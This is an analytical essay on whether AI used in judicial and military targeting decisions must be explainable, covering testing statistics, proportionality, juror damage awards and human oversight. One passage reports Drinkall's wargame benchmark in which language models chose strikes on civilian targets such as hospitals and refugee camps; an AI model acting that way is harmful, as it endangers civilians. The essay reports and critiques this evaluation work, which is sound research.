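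Hill's main example is an extreme case in which an AI turns the universe into paper clips because this fulfils its instructions. In a milder case, mentioned in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Human drivers also make many mistakes, but other drivers can more or less anticipate them.

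The same worry applies to discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues had answered that both people and machines are biased, and that compulsory software updates could serve the same purpose as continuing education for professionals. Hill thinks this answer deals with prejudice that software copies from people, but not with new forms of unfairness that no one is looking for, which plausible stated reasons would help to hide. Hill also does not regard the stricter requirement as a double standard, because it would apply equally to a new kind of human whose mind was as unfamiliar and changeable as AI.

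Hill is rather generous to human decision-makers. The law of armed conflict exists because commanders have often decided badly, and inconsistently from one commander to the next. More seriously, Hill's criteria (that a decision process be stable, uniform and safe) don't obviously require explanation. An opaque model that had gone unaltered for ten years, and whose errors were well documented, might satisfy them. The argument is strongest against systems that are new, frequently updated, or used in conditions unlike those of their tests, and military software is often all three.

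### One error in thousands of cases

A fault in a widely used model affects everyone the model scores. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making* notes that harms intrinsic to the design scale up with the number of decisions. The comparison that Zerilli and colleagues draw with a supreme court's ruling is limited, because lawyers can read a ruling and challenge it the next day, whereas a model can repeat an error for years before anyone sees the pattern.

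Scale also weakens review when the reviewer relies on the same system as the original decision-maker. Suppose that a trial judge and an appeal judge each get one case in ten wrong, and that their errors are independent. Both will be wrong in only one case in a hundred. If both simply follow the same risk score, and the score is wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong in one case in ten, and the appeal will correct none of the errors. The true difference is smaller because real judges share training and prejudices, so their errors are not independent. Still, the institutions that Maclure describes are valuable partly because several people think separately.

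There are also arguments against a higher standard for AI. Engineers can correct a faulty model once for everybody, and thousands of decisions by one model give an auditor far more evidence than any single judge's record.

When many units use the same model, explaining it also takes less effort per user. Six months spent working out why a model mistakes trucks on desert tracks for missile launchers will benefit every unit that uses it, while the same time spent on one analyst's habits would benefit, at best, the people who work with that analyst. This is a reason to expect more explanation from AI even if it is no more opaque or dangerous than people are.

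### Consideration for the person affected

A judge who refuses bail without reading the file has wronged the defendant, even if the refusal is correct. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers have a duty of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using opaque systems sometimes breaches it. They treat a breach as a weighty reason against using such a system, though other reasons could outweigh it.

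The evidential part of the duty covers accuracy, whether available evidence was neglected, and whether morally inadmissible evidence was used. A judge may be unable to tell from an opaque score whether it took account of the defendant's new job or used ethnicity. The practical part covers how the decision-maker gets from the evidence to a decision, for instance whether anyone weighed what detention would do to the defendant's family.

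*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) argues that a person who approves an opaque recommendation without knowing the reasons for it is acting as the system's instrument, and can only say afterwards that "the AI said so".

This seems too harsh as a general rule, given how much people rely on experts and instruments they don't understand. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends the view that scientists can take proper responsibility for AI whose workings they don't know. This is a useful corrective, coming from someone who also thinks human decisions can be more transparent than those of AI. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can give explanations that satisfy the moral demand for them, and considers judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

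*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, published in Internet Policy Review, argues that because a judge's motives are hidden anyway, only the quality of the justifying reasons matters. On this view, AI meets the legal requirement if it can give reasons as good as a person's.

Good written reasons used to be some evidence that a person had thought about the case, but generative AI can now produce them with little human effort. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how software could match a case to similar past ones, recommend the same result and write the justification for an overworked official to approve. It also raises the question of whether thinking is a duty that officials may not delegate. If officials owe the defendant consideration, a well-written paragraph no longer shows that they gave it.

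### Interpretable models and accuracy

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. In an argument Peters quotes, she reasons that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would itself be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and since people can't follow the model, they may not know where. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its calculation is also its explanation.

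Buijsman cites four empirical studies from 2020 to 2022 that failed to find a clear inverse relationship between accuracy and explainability, which weakens the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. A trade-off may still exist, and a result for one kind of data may not hold for another. If there is a trade-off, requiring explainability could do harm. The ethicist Alex London, whom Buijsman quotes, warns that if hospitals put explainability ahead of accuracy, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed. But a vendor who says a risk score has to be opaque to be accurate should have to demonstrate it.

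Some predictions don't need a complex model. *Supervising Automated Decisions* describes a 1943 study in which a psychologist named Sarbin predicted the grades of 162 first-year college students with an equation that had two inputs, their rank at school and an aptitude test score. The equation did slightly better than university counsellors who also had interviews, personality tests and their own impressions. Another equation used two test scores to predict which naval trainees would succeed at an electricians' school, and it did better than interviewers. These studies compared simple formulas with people, not with neural networks, but bail scores are similar because they also use a short list of facts about a person. Arrest and conviction records are also a poor measure of who reoffends, so a complicated model may find little that a simple one misses.

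Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing and no weighted sum of pixels will reliably identify a missile launcher. Engineers can build networks that first detect named parts, such as axles or a tube, or match regions of an image to stored examples, and then combine the results in a simple sum. With matching, an analyst can see which part of a vehicle resembled which training image and reject a bad match. Such a model is only partly interpretable, because a neural network still measures the similarity.

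An interpretable model can sort documents into categories using a short list of weighted words, but none can summarise a case file or draft an order. A rule that permitted only fully interpretable models would probably do little harm to courts' risk scoring, but it would bar judges from using language models and armed forces from using most of the image recognition in Maven.

Buijsman stops short of such a rule and asks whether a person can explain the final decision without relying on the opaque output. If a judge uses a language model to find a precedent, how the model found it matters much less, because the judge can read the case and cite it. But a judge who adopts an opaque risk score has nothing comparable to read.

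## The case for testing and justification in place of explanation

A judge may be unable to follow how software arrived at a risk score, but can still ask how often such scores have been right and whether there is a good case for detaining this defendant. Supporters of the justification view think that satisfactory answers to both questions are enough, and that neither people nor AI systems need to reveal how they actually decided.

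### Motives and good reasons

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) bases the view on the distinction between motivating reasons, which led someone to a decision, and normative reasons, which would make the decision right.

Post hoc methods such as LIME are meant to supply an AI system's motivating reasons, but Babic and colleagues think they usually fail. A justification offers only normative reasons, which people can give without looking inside the system. They can also give them after the event, since a justification isn't meant to describe how the decision came about.

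Two medical cases illustrate the difference. In one, a neural network predicts when a patient will die, and doctors must decide whether to tell the patient. That decision depends on the patient's dignity and autonomy and on how the news might affect the rest of their life. Knowing how the network made its prediction would not settle it. In the other case, an algorithm allocates scarce donor organs, and the main question is whether the allocation is fair.

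Babic and colleagues then describe a queue for organs that seems impossible to defend. The 50 Black patients are aged 21 to 30 and in good health, the 50 White patients are aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and the algorithm ranks every White patient above every Black patient. They concede that someone might still defend this order if a coin toss had produced it. The same list could therefore be outrageous or merely unlucky depending on how it was produced, which means that justifying a decision sometimes requires facts about the process. But it is much easier to establish that somebody tossed a coin than to establish what a neural network computed.

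They think justifications are most clearly needed for sensitive decisions and those with severe consequences, and their examples include automated legal judgments and AI on the battlefield. One benefit is that the people in charge have to commit to something others can challenge.

### Trust without understanding

Scientists still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, yet people have trusted it for decades. Babic and colleagues attribute trust in such drugs to clinical trials and to the institutions that run and check them. They also point out that understanding can destroy trust. If a simple, transparent formula for allocating organs marked patients down for driving a red sports car, people would trust it less once they understood it.

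According to Buijsman, Alex London similarly argues that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, so there is no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. The history of surgery gives this argument some support. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. This explanation was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false.

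Others defend explanation in medicine. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply to the charge that preferring interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice". *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify a decision they made with AI, in which case explanation and justification are compatible.

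Testing also provides somewhat less assurance for software than for drugs. A paracetamol tablet contains the same molecule every year, while developers keep changing their models. Drug regulators are separate from the companies whose products they approve, whereas armed forces conduct the legal reviews of their own weapons.

Babic and colleagues draw a closer comparison with appeal judges. In US federal courts, an appeal judge normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and reviews the reasons the trial judge gave. The appeal judge may privately suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor is too friendly to the police, but this suspicion makes no legal difference if the stated reasons are sound.

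They make one exception, in a footnote, for evidence that a judge was bribed. This is a significant concession, because a bribed judge can still write a flawless judgment, and the bribe would be irrelevant if only the stated reasons counted. An enemy could similarly tamper with a neural network's training data, and a commander would want to know about that however strong the case for a particular strike looked.

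### Decisions that need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the duty to explain depends on the decision rather than on who makes it. Robbins would expect his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started to dance. Similarly, a bank's fraud detector doesn't need to explain why it blocked a card, because the customer can confirm the payment.

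Babic and colleagues are sympathetic to this, since a justification is an account of the decision itself. But Robbins's position is hard to use in support of the case here, because his examples of decisions that do need an explanation include criminal sentencing and weapons targeting. He concludes that machine learning should not make such decisions at all.

The "catch" in his title is that an explanation helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and those people could write the rules themselves instead of training a model. Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which factors should count without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might decide to admit students on college grades and admission test scores alone, and still need a model to find the best combination. Image recognition is a clearer counterexample, because nobody can write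 down a rule that picks out a missile launcher from pixels, even though everyone may agree on what one is.

Robbins is less strict about software that only assists. One program that listens to emergency calls detected cardiac arrest with 93 percent accuracy, against 73 percent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins would judge it on accuracy alone and says it cannot cause harm, because the operator would have missed any case that the program misses. That is true only if operators listen as carefully with the program as they did without it.

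Accurate software may also fail to improve decisions because people ignore its advice. Buijsman cites an experiment in which participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent of the time with advice from an AI system that was right 86 percent of the time. This was mainly because they kept their first answer in most cases where the system disagreed. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this, so tests should include the people who will use it.

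### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a model labels 300 test vehicles without a mistake. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a run would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9 percent when p is 1 percent. Either the error rate is below about 1 percent, then, or the testers had the kind of luck that comes less than one time in 20. For n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that solves

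(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The table applies this to 13,000 labels, the number of targets Maven reportedly helped strike in 38 days. The calculation assumes one label per target and no human correction.

| Trials without a failure | Error rate they can rule out | Mistakes still possible in 13,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
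| 30 | Above about 10% | About 1,300 |
| 300 | Above about 1% | About 130 |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | About 13 |
| 39,000 | Above about 0.008% | About 1 |

To support an error rate below 1 percent, testers need about 300 trials if the system makes no mistakes and about 470 if it makes one.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred frames from one video of one truck are closer to one trial than to 300. A perfect score in the desert is weak evidence of how the system will perform in forests, and strictly speaking, testing has to start again from zero whenever the model is retrained.

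Testers also have to choose the right error rate to measure. Suppose 10,000 trucks pass under a drone and 10 of them are missile launchers. A model that flags all 10, along with 1 percent of the ordinary trucks, is about 99 percent accurate. But about 100 of its 110 flags are wrong, so an analyst who trusted them would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

A model can pass a fair test and still be dangerous when used for something else. One model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was correct, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who could safely go home would have endangered them. Those who put testing first usually respond that each model should be restricted to the task on which it was tested. That is sensible, but nobody could know that the restriction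 mattered here until someone noticed how the model treated asthma.

### Applying this to targeting

Vehicle recognition suits testing because there is a right answer, which testers on a range can confirm by inspecting the vehicle. But the enemy has good reason to make the battlefield unlike the range, by building decoys or hiding launchers under farm netting. Software that detects tumours doesn't face this problem, because tumours don't change their appearance in response to it. Armed forces can keep testing during a war, though it is often hard to establish afterwards what a destroyed vehicle was.

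An explanation can improve the tests. If engineers learn that their model relies on desert tracks, they know to test it on launchers parked on tarmac and on ordinary trucks in the desert. Without the explanation, they might run thousands of trials without including either case.

There is no agreed correct answer to whether expected civilian harm is "excessive", but parts of the judgement can be tested. Analysts can compare forecasts of civilian deaths with later counts, where reliable counts exist, and check whether the software gives the same answer when only the civilians' nationality changes. To test how the software weighs civilian harm against military advantage, they could at best measure how often it agrees with a panel of military lawyers, who may not agree with one another.

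In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tried to measure how far language models respect targeting rules. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, in a 14-turn air conflict. On every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen were strikes, divided equally among military targets, civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp, and "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or power station, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations, set in three regions of the world, for each of three models, all since superseded.

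| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google DeepMind) | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The gap in civilian strikes between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically clear, while the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 could be due to chance. Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average casualty figure per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

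These scores have limits. The list labelled each target, so the benchmark measured whether the models would attack a refugee camp, not whether they could recognise one. Half the options were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged aggression, and there was no human baseline. The attack rate also depends on the unit counted. LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilian targets in two-thirds of its simulations but in only about 1.4 percent of its choices, because each simulation contained 252 choices (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns).

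The benchmark can compare models under identical conditions, and a bad score is a good reason to examine a model more closely before giving it any part in planning strikes. A perfect score would prove much less. By the 3/n rule, 30 simulations without a civilian strike would show only that such strikes occur in fewer than about 10 percent of simulations like these. The benchmark also does not measure proportionality, because it counts dual-use strikes without judging whether the harm was excessive.

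### Good reasons for bad decisions

An obvious objection to relying on justification is that a clever person or a language model can justify almost anything. For example, a bank's software might refuse a Black applicant because his credit score of 680 is below 720, but refuse similar White applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each refusal looks reasonable until somebody compares the two groups.

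Supporters of the justification view propose auditing the stated reasons across many cases, which doesn't require anyone to look inside the software. This is well suited to a bank with thousands of similar applications, but less suited to military strikes, which differ more from one another and whose records are often secret.

Supporters disagree about whether software should write the justifications. Babic and colleagues think it should not, at least for now, because facts alone cannot determine which values to put first. Others have proposed pairing an opaque model with a second model that generates justifications for the first one's recommendations. In their example, an AI system recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a man with advanced cancer, partly because of his ethnicity. He might well reject the advice if he were told only this. But his ethnicity was a proxy for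 something that matters to him. He comes from a culture centred on food, and chemotherapy would take away his enjoyment of eating. The second model could provide that justification.

This is the best example in favour of justification over explanation, because the faithful explanation would mislead the patient. The justification works because he can check its argument against his own life. Defenders of justification also expect that an argument for a wrong recommendation will usually contain a mistake that an expert can catch. That seems optimistic when the expert has a few minutes and the argument depends on facts that only the software has supplied.

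Another objection is that a good average does not justify an individual decision. Robbins imagines a nurse asking why a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient, and being told that the decision must have been right because the surgeon is the best heart surgeon in the world. Buijsman traces the opposite view to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. On this idea, a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and each verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure. But a court also examines the evidence against the particular defendant, whereas a reliability score only measures how often a system is right.

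Babic and colleagues avoid the surgeon's mistake by requiring a justification as well as reliability. But a justification depends on facts. "The launcher was about to fire and the road was empty" is a good reason for a strike only if there was a launcher. When an analyst can confirm this from the video, the reason doesn't depend on the software. When the software's label is the only evidence, the justification is no more certain than the label, and the commander can rely only on the test record. A judge with a risk score is usually better placed than an analyst looking at a blurred shape under a net, because the judge's file may show two missed hearings, while the analyst may have only the label.

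## The case for keeping the weighing of lives and rights with people

Suppose an analyst has confirmed that a truck is a missile launcher, and the software has fully explained why it identified the truck as one. The launcher is parked beside an apartment block, and the best forecast is that a strike would kill six civilians. Somebody must still decide whether six deaths would be excessive. Supporters of human judgement hold that the law gives this decision to a person, however well the software explains its output.

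Some advocates of leaving these decisions to people argue that machines cannot weigh lives and rights, and some argue that machines should not do so even if they can. The two claims often appear together, but evidence about what AI can do mainly bears on the first.

### The commander's judgement

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, which somebody has to apply to the circumstances. Anyone with a radar gun can check whether a driver broke the limit, but deciding whether civilian deaths are "excessive" in relation to military advantage means applying a standard to two things that have no common unit. The usual test is what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, and two reasonable commanders can disagree.

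Germany has stated that "no abstract calculations" are possible in assessing military advantage. A launcher might matter a great deal the night before an offensive and very little a week later. That position doesn't rule out forecasting how many civilians a strike would kill, which is a different part of the assessment.

Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, is more suspicious of numbers in general and argues that relying on metrics narrows what commanders count as civilian harm. The treaty rule covers injury and damage to civilian property as well as deaths. Dorsey reads "injury" to include mental harm, and would also count displacement and lost livelihoods. Estimation tools concentrate on deaths and often leave out later effects. If a strike cuts the power to a pumping station, for example, the estimate may leave out the people who fall ill from dirty water.

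Dorsey also worries that commanders may make decisions in the wrong order. They must first take all feasible precautions, such as waiting until a street is empty, and only then ask whether the remaining harm would be excessive. A commander who sees an estimate below the casualty cut-off value may skip the precautions. This seems the most useful part of the argument because it shows how an accurate estimate could still lead to an unlawful strike.

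The evidence comes mostly from history and legal doctrine, going back to the Vietnam War, rather than from experiments with commanders. Part of the complaint is about poor metrics, which engineers could improve. Software might forecast displacement or power cuts better than a hurried staff officer. Dorsey would presumably answer that some harm can't be measured, and that people neglect whatever is missing from the numbers.

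Woodcock, another scholar of the law of armed conflict, is concerned with how software presents choices. Some software might recommend an answer, such as that an attack is proportionate. Woodcock considers such software unfit for purpose, because it would rely on correlations in past data while the law requires a judgement about the particular attack. Other software only supplies information, but it still selects and arranges what the commander sees. If the screen shows a launcher and four weapons that could destroy it, the commander may compare the weapons without asking whether to strike at all. Software that gives no legal advice can therefore still displace some of the commander's legal reasoning.

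The objection to learning from past data may also apply to human commanders. They learn from past cases too, and Dorsey wants their training to include more comparisons with earlier strikes. Woodcock thinks people can tell which features of a past case are relevant, whereas machine learning finds only correlations. This description of machine learning was reasonable for most military software in 2023, when Woodcock was writing, but it is much less clearly true of current language models.

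Woodcock also rejects the question of whether AI could comply with the law better than people do. The law of armed conflict limits the effects of attacks, but Woodcock reads it as also requiring a certain quality of reasoning from the people who order them. Software that caused fewer civilian deaths might still fail to satisfy the law, because no person had done the weighing.

### What judges owe the parties

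*Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) classes transparency as an "easy" problem of using AI in law, meaning that people can imagine what would solve it, even though it may be difficult in practice. The hard problem is whether law made by AI would deserve the same authority as law made by people, even if its reasoning were flawless. Avery suspects that law's authority may depend on people taking part in making it, whereas patients can accept a successful operation regardless of who or what performed it.

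One of Avery's examples is a woman who goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine. Software could process her statement, apply the rules correctly and print a decision. But a hearing is also supposed to give her somebody who will listen, respond to her arguments and take responsibility for the result. Avery draws here on the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who defends "a rule of persons, not machines".

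Mercy is another reason to keep these decisions with people. If a litigant misses a strict deadline because she is in a coma, a judge may look for a way around the rule, and most people would want the judge to try.

Judges also develop the law. Avery points out that people never finish arguing about what concepts such as justice mean, and that the law changes through this argument. An AI system that produced rulings without taking part in the argument would cut it short. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the related argument that a legitimate interpretation of a contract or statute requires more than putting words on a page, which any human or computer can do. It says supporters of using language models have not yet given a plausible account of what else is required.

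*Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the assumption that software could replace a judge as long as it produced the same decisions with the same reasons. That assumption treats decisions and their justifications as the only things a court produces.

### Whether a language model can do the weighing

In the war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy, unlike the federal judges. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make the model behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another version, by telling it to consider sympathy. Even when the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

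That summary, which the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, suggests that departing from the rules may be an essential feature of good judging. One appeal is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially as the effect of sympathy shrank when more judges took part. It is also not obvious that a general's remorse should affect whether the law requires "specific direction", so the model being tested may have been right to ignore it.

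A later experiment gave newer models the car-accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to federal judges. The models had to decide which state's law applied to the accident, under either a fixed rule or an open-ended standard. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time under both, while the judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School, were inconsistent and occasionally made mistakes. But the experimenters counted any departure from the law as an error, and acknowledged that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion it allows. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the models would use discretion well.

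Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested more directly how people and models handle conflicts between rules and justice. They compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the two, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice.

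Asking these models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, although Posner and Saran had found little or no such effect. So at least part of the rigidity depends on the instructions, and developers have since released several generations of models. I doubt the claim that AI cannot balance rules against justice will last long if this is the main evidence for it.

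Models also differ in their value judgments. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions by five AI systems about whether to break a contract when a better offer arrives and the other side can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. A court that used either model for such questions would also be adopting that model's position on them, perhaps without realizing it.

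None of these experiments tested proportionality in attack, where the facts are less certain and there are no agreed answers to score against. But the experiments show that models can apply open-ended legal terms to short written cases, so a blanket claim that models cannot make this kind of judgement is hard to defend.

One version of the claim cannot be tested by experiment. Avery describes the legal scholar Joshua Davis's argument that moral judgement requires a first-person point of view, so an AI system without experiences could only simulate it. Woodcock similarly connects the ability to value human life with being sentient and mortal. If weighing requires experience by definition, better decisions are not evidence that a machine can do it. But the definition gives no reason to expect the machine's decisions to be worse. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why the decision-maker's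 experience matters, which is an argument about what machines should do.

### Whether it should

In a 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner gave one reason for leaving close cases to people. When a case could go either way, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A human coin toss is no more accurate than a machine's, but it gives the losing side somebody to argue with.

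Hietsch, in *The Ethical Case for Algorithmic Adjudication*, cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq's argument that people have no inherent right to a human decision in the justice system. A legal positivist, who thinks that law gets its validity from the procedure that produced it, could add that a legislature might authorise AI judges. Avery answers this objection by distinguishing formal validity from legitimacy in the eyes of the people governed.

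Researchers can test whether people see AI judges as legitimate. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found a "human-AI fairness gap", with people generally rating proceedings before a human judge as fairer. In some circumstances, however, participants thought a robot court was no less fair than a human one. These results modestly support Avery by suggesting that people care who decides, but they also suggest that a human judge's advantage may not be permanent.

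Critics of the human-judgement view often argue that human weighing is too inconsistent to deserve protection. Wills, a researcher at the University of Plymouth, notes that the order of the evidence and having to give an interim opinion partway through a case can sway even judges. Neither influence is related to mercy. Katz and Zamir found far less variation in the models' decisions, though they also discuss the drawbacks of consistency.

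Human judgement is harder to defend if it produces worse results. Suppose software, tested against a panel of military lawyers, made better proportionality judgements than commanders and would save 100 civilian lives a year. A supporter of human judgement must either deny that this could happen or explain why human weighing is worth the extra deaths.

Being heard is a much stronger reason to leave decisions with judges than with commanders. The woman contesting her fine might accept a slightly higher risk of error in exchange for a hearing before a human judge. The people in the apartment block beside the launcher get no hearing and never meet the commander, and presumably they care most about surviving. Leaving the decision with a commander does mean there is somebody to investigate or prosecute afterwards, which may make commanders more careful.

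### The person who only approves

Commanders and judges rarely do all the weighing themselves. Commanders depend on lawyers, intelligence staff and software that estimates collateral damage, and Woodcock accepts that legal judgement in targeting belongs to a team. Judges have clerks who draft opinions, and many follow sentencing guidelines. It's fair to ask why a language model may not write the first draft if a clerk may.

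Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, examine "simulated judgments", in which a language model contributes to the written opinion while the judge keeps ultimate control over the reasoning and responsibility for the decision. The judge's actual control will vary. Avery recounts how Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the answer in a judgment. Birss already knew what the paragraph should say, so he could easily check it. But a judge who asks for a draft on whether a father should lose custody of his children, and signs it because it reads well, has not weighed the rights at stake.

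Public opinion may do little to prevent human review from becoming a formality. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which they asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Adding the human reviewer eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partially in some other groups.

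Many participants were satisfied with a person who did very little judging, which weakens the argument that perceived fairness shows real human judgement matters. A court that cared only about its reputation could employ a reviewer to approve whatever the software recommended, and an armed force could have an officer approve targets in the same way.

Dorsey fears that commanders will come to only endorse outputs they cannot trace, and will gradually lose the skill to do anything else. Dorsey would therefore preserve time for deliberation and check the software against other intelligence, even when this slows an operation. That gives up some of the speed that armed forces buy the software for.

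But the commander needs more than time to decide whether six deaths would be excessive. They also need to know where the figure of six came from, whether it includes people in the basement, and how it would change if the strike waited until morning. Supporters of the human-judgement view may deny that an explanation can replace the commander's decision, but the commander can't make that decision properly without an explanation.

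## How people turn qualitative judgements into numbers

In the example of the launcher beside an apartment block, the six expected deaths are a forecast. A commander who calls six deaths "excessive" is using a second number, a limit somewhere below six for that launcher. Judges and juries also have to turn words into numbers when they award damages for a "severe" injury or set a prison term for a "serious" crime.

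On the equal-standard view, turning a qualitative judgement into a number is one more thing that people do without being able to explain how. On the higher-standard view, software should do better, since its developers can write the conversion down. Supporters of the justification view ask only whether someone can defend the resulting figure. Supporters of the human-judgement view distrust the conversion itself. Dorsey, for example, argues that metrics erode judgement.

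### From an injury to a dollar award

American juries have to put a price on pain and suffering, and the law gives them no formula for it. Hans and Reyna (2011), in *To Dollars from Sense*, proposed that jurors reach a figure in stages:

1. They form a general impression, or gist, of how bad the injury is.
2. They decide whether it deserves any money at all.
3. They rank the deserved award as low, medium or high.
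4. They look for a number that feels low, medium or high to them. It may come from everyday life (a million dollars is a lot) or from the case, such as the medical bills or the sum the lawyer asked for.

In practice the stages overlap. The model is based on a psychological theory that people store exact details and general meaning separately and rely mostly on the meaning when they decide. Jurors can therefore rank an injury fairly easily, but they can't work out from the injury whether "high" means $200,000 or $2 million.

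In *From Meaning to Money*, Hans, Helm and Reyna (2018) tested the last stage on 154 students, who read a summary of an injury case and set an award. Most were first asked whether the award should be above or below a figure, which was either $50,000 or $1.5 million. Some were told that the figure was a typical income (yearly for $50,000, lifetime for $1.5 million), and others that it was the cost of renovating the courtroom.

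| Figure mentioned | Average award when the figure was an income | Average award when it was the renovation cost |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $78,483 | $80,117 |
| $1.5 million | $552,433 | $350,567 |

The difference between the two averages in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. But after Hans and colleagues controlled for how the students saw the two parties and for some other differences between them, the larger figure clearly raised awards only when it described an income.

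One study concludes that courts could help jurors by giving them meaningful numbers. That may be true, but a yearly income and a lifetime income are both meaningful, and students who saw the lifetime figure awarded seven times as much as those who saw the yearly one. A number can help jurors decide on an award without being the right number, and whoever chooses it has a lot of influence over the result.

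The students were also unsure of their own figures. On average, the lowest award they would have accepted was about $93,000 and the highest about $528,000. Awards they described as "medium" varied the most. Numeracy had no detectable effect on the size of the awards, and the more numerate students found it harder to settle on a figure.

Hans, Reed and colleagues, in *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions*, tried to help jurors both rank the harm and put a number on it. Across three experiments, more than 1,000 participants considered a case in which a high school athlete sued over a concussion with either mild or severe effects. In some versions, the athlete's lawyer explained how to judge whether the harm was low, medium or high. In others, the lawyer also attached a sum to each level ($25,000, $250,000 and $1 million).

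Participants didn't need help ranking the injuries by severity. In the first experiment, the typical award (the geometric mean) was about $19,000 for the mild injury and $160,000 for the severe one, and guidance did not significantly widen that gap. Suggested sums made awards for severe injuries vary less in all three experiments. But agreement on a lawyer's suggestion is weak evidence that the suggestion is correct, and in the first experiment the suggested sums also raised awards.

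### Shared outrage and scattered dollars

Punitive damages are sums that a court adds to punish a defendant. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and had them judge ten short cases in which a customer sued a company over an injury. People largely agreed on how outrageous each company's behaviour was and how severely it should be punished. Rich and poor, old and young, and Black, white and Hispanic participants ranked the cases similarly. But they did not agree when asked to name a sum of money.

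The likely reason is that a scale of dollars has no top. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, the technical account of the same research, point out that judgements on unbounded scales usually behave like this. A simple way to write it is

award = m × s

where s is how severe the case seems and m is a personal multiplier that converts severity into dollars. Suppose two jurors both find one case twice as bad as another. The first awards $50,000 and $100,000, and the second awards $2 million and $4 million. They agree perfectly about the cases, but their multipliers differ by a factor of 40.

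Something like this seems to have happened in Alabama, where buyers sued BMW. According to *Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, 2002), two juries heard identical cases in the same court before the same judge, and one awarded $4 million in punitive damages while the other awarded nothing. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of the book, lists among the book's main findings that awards become larger and more variable when jurors deliberate.

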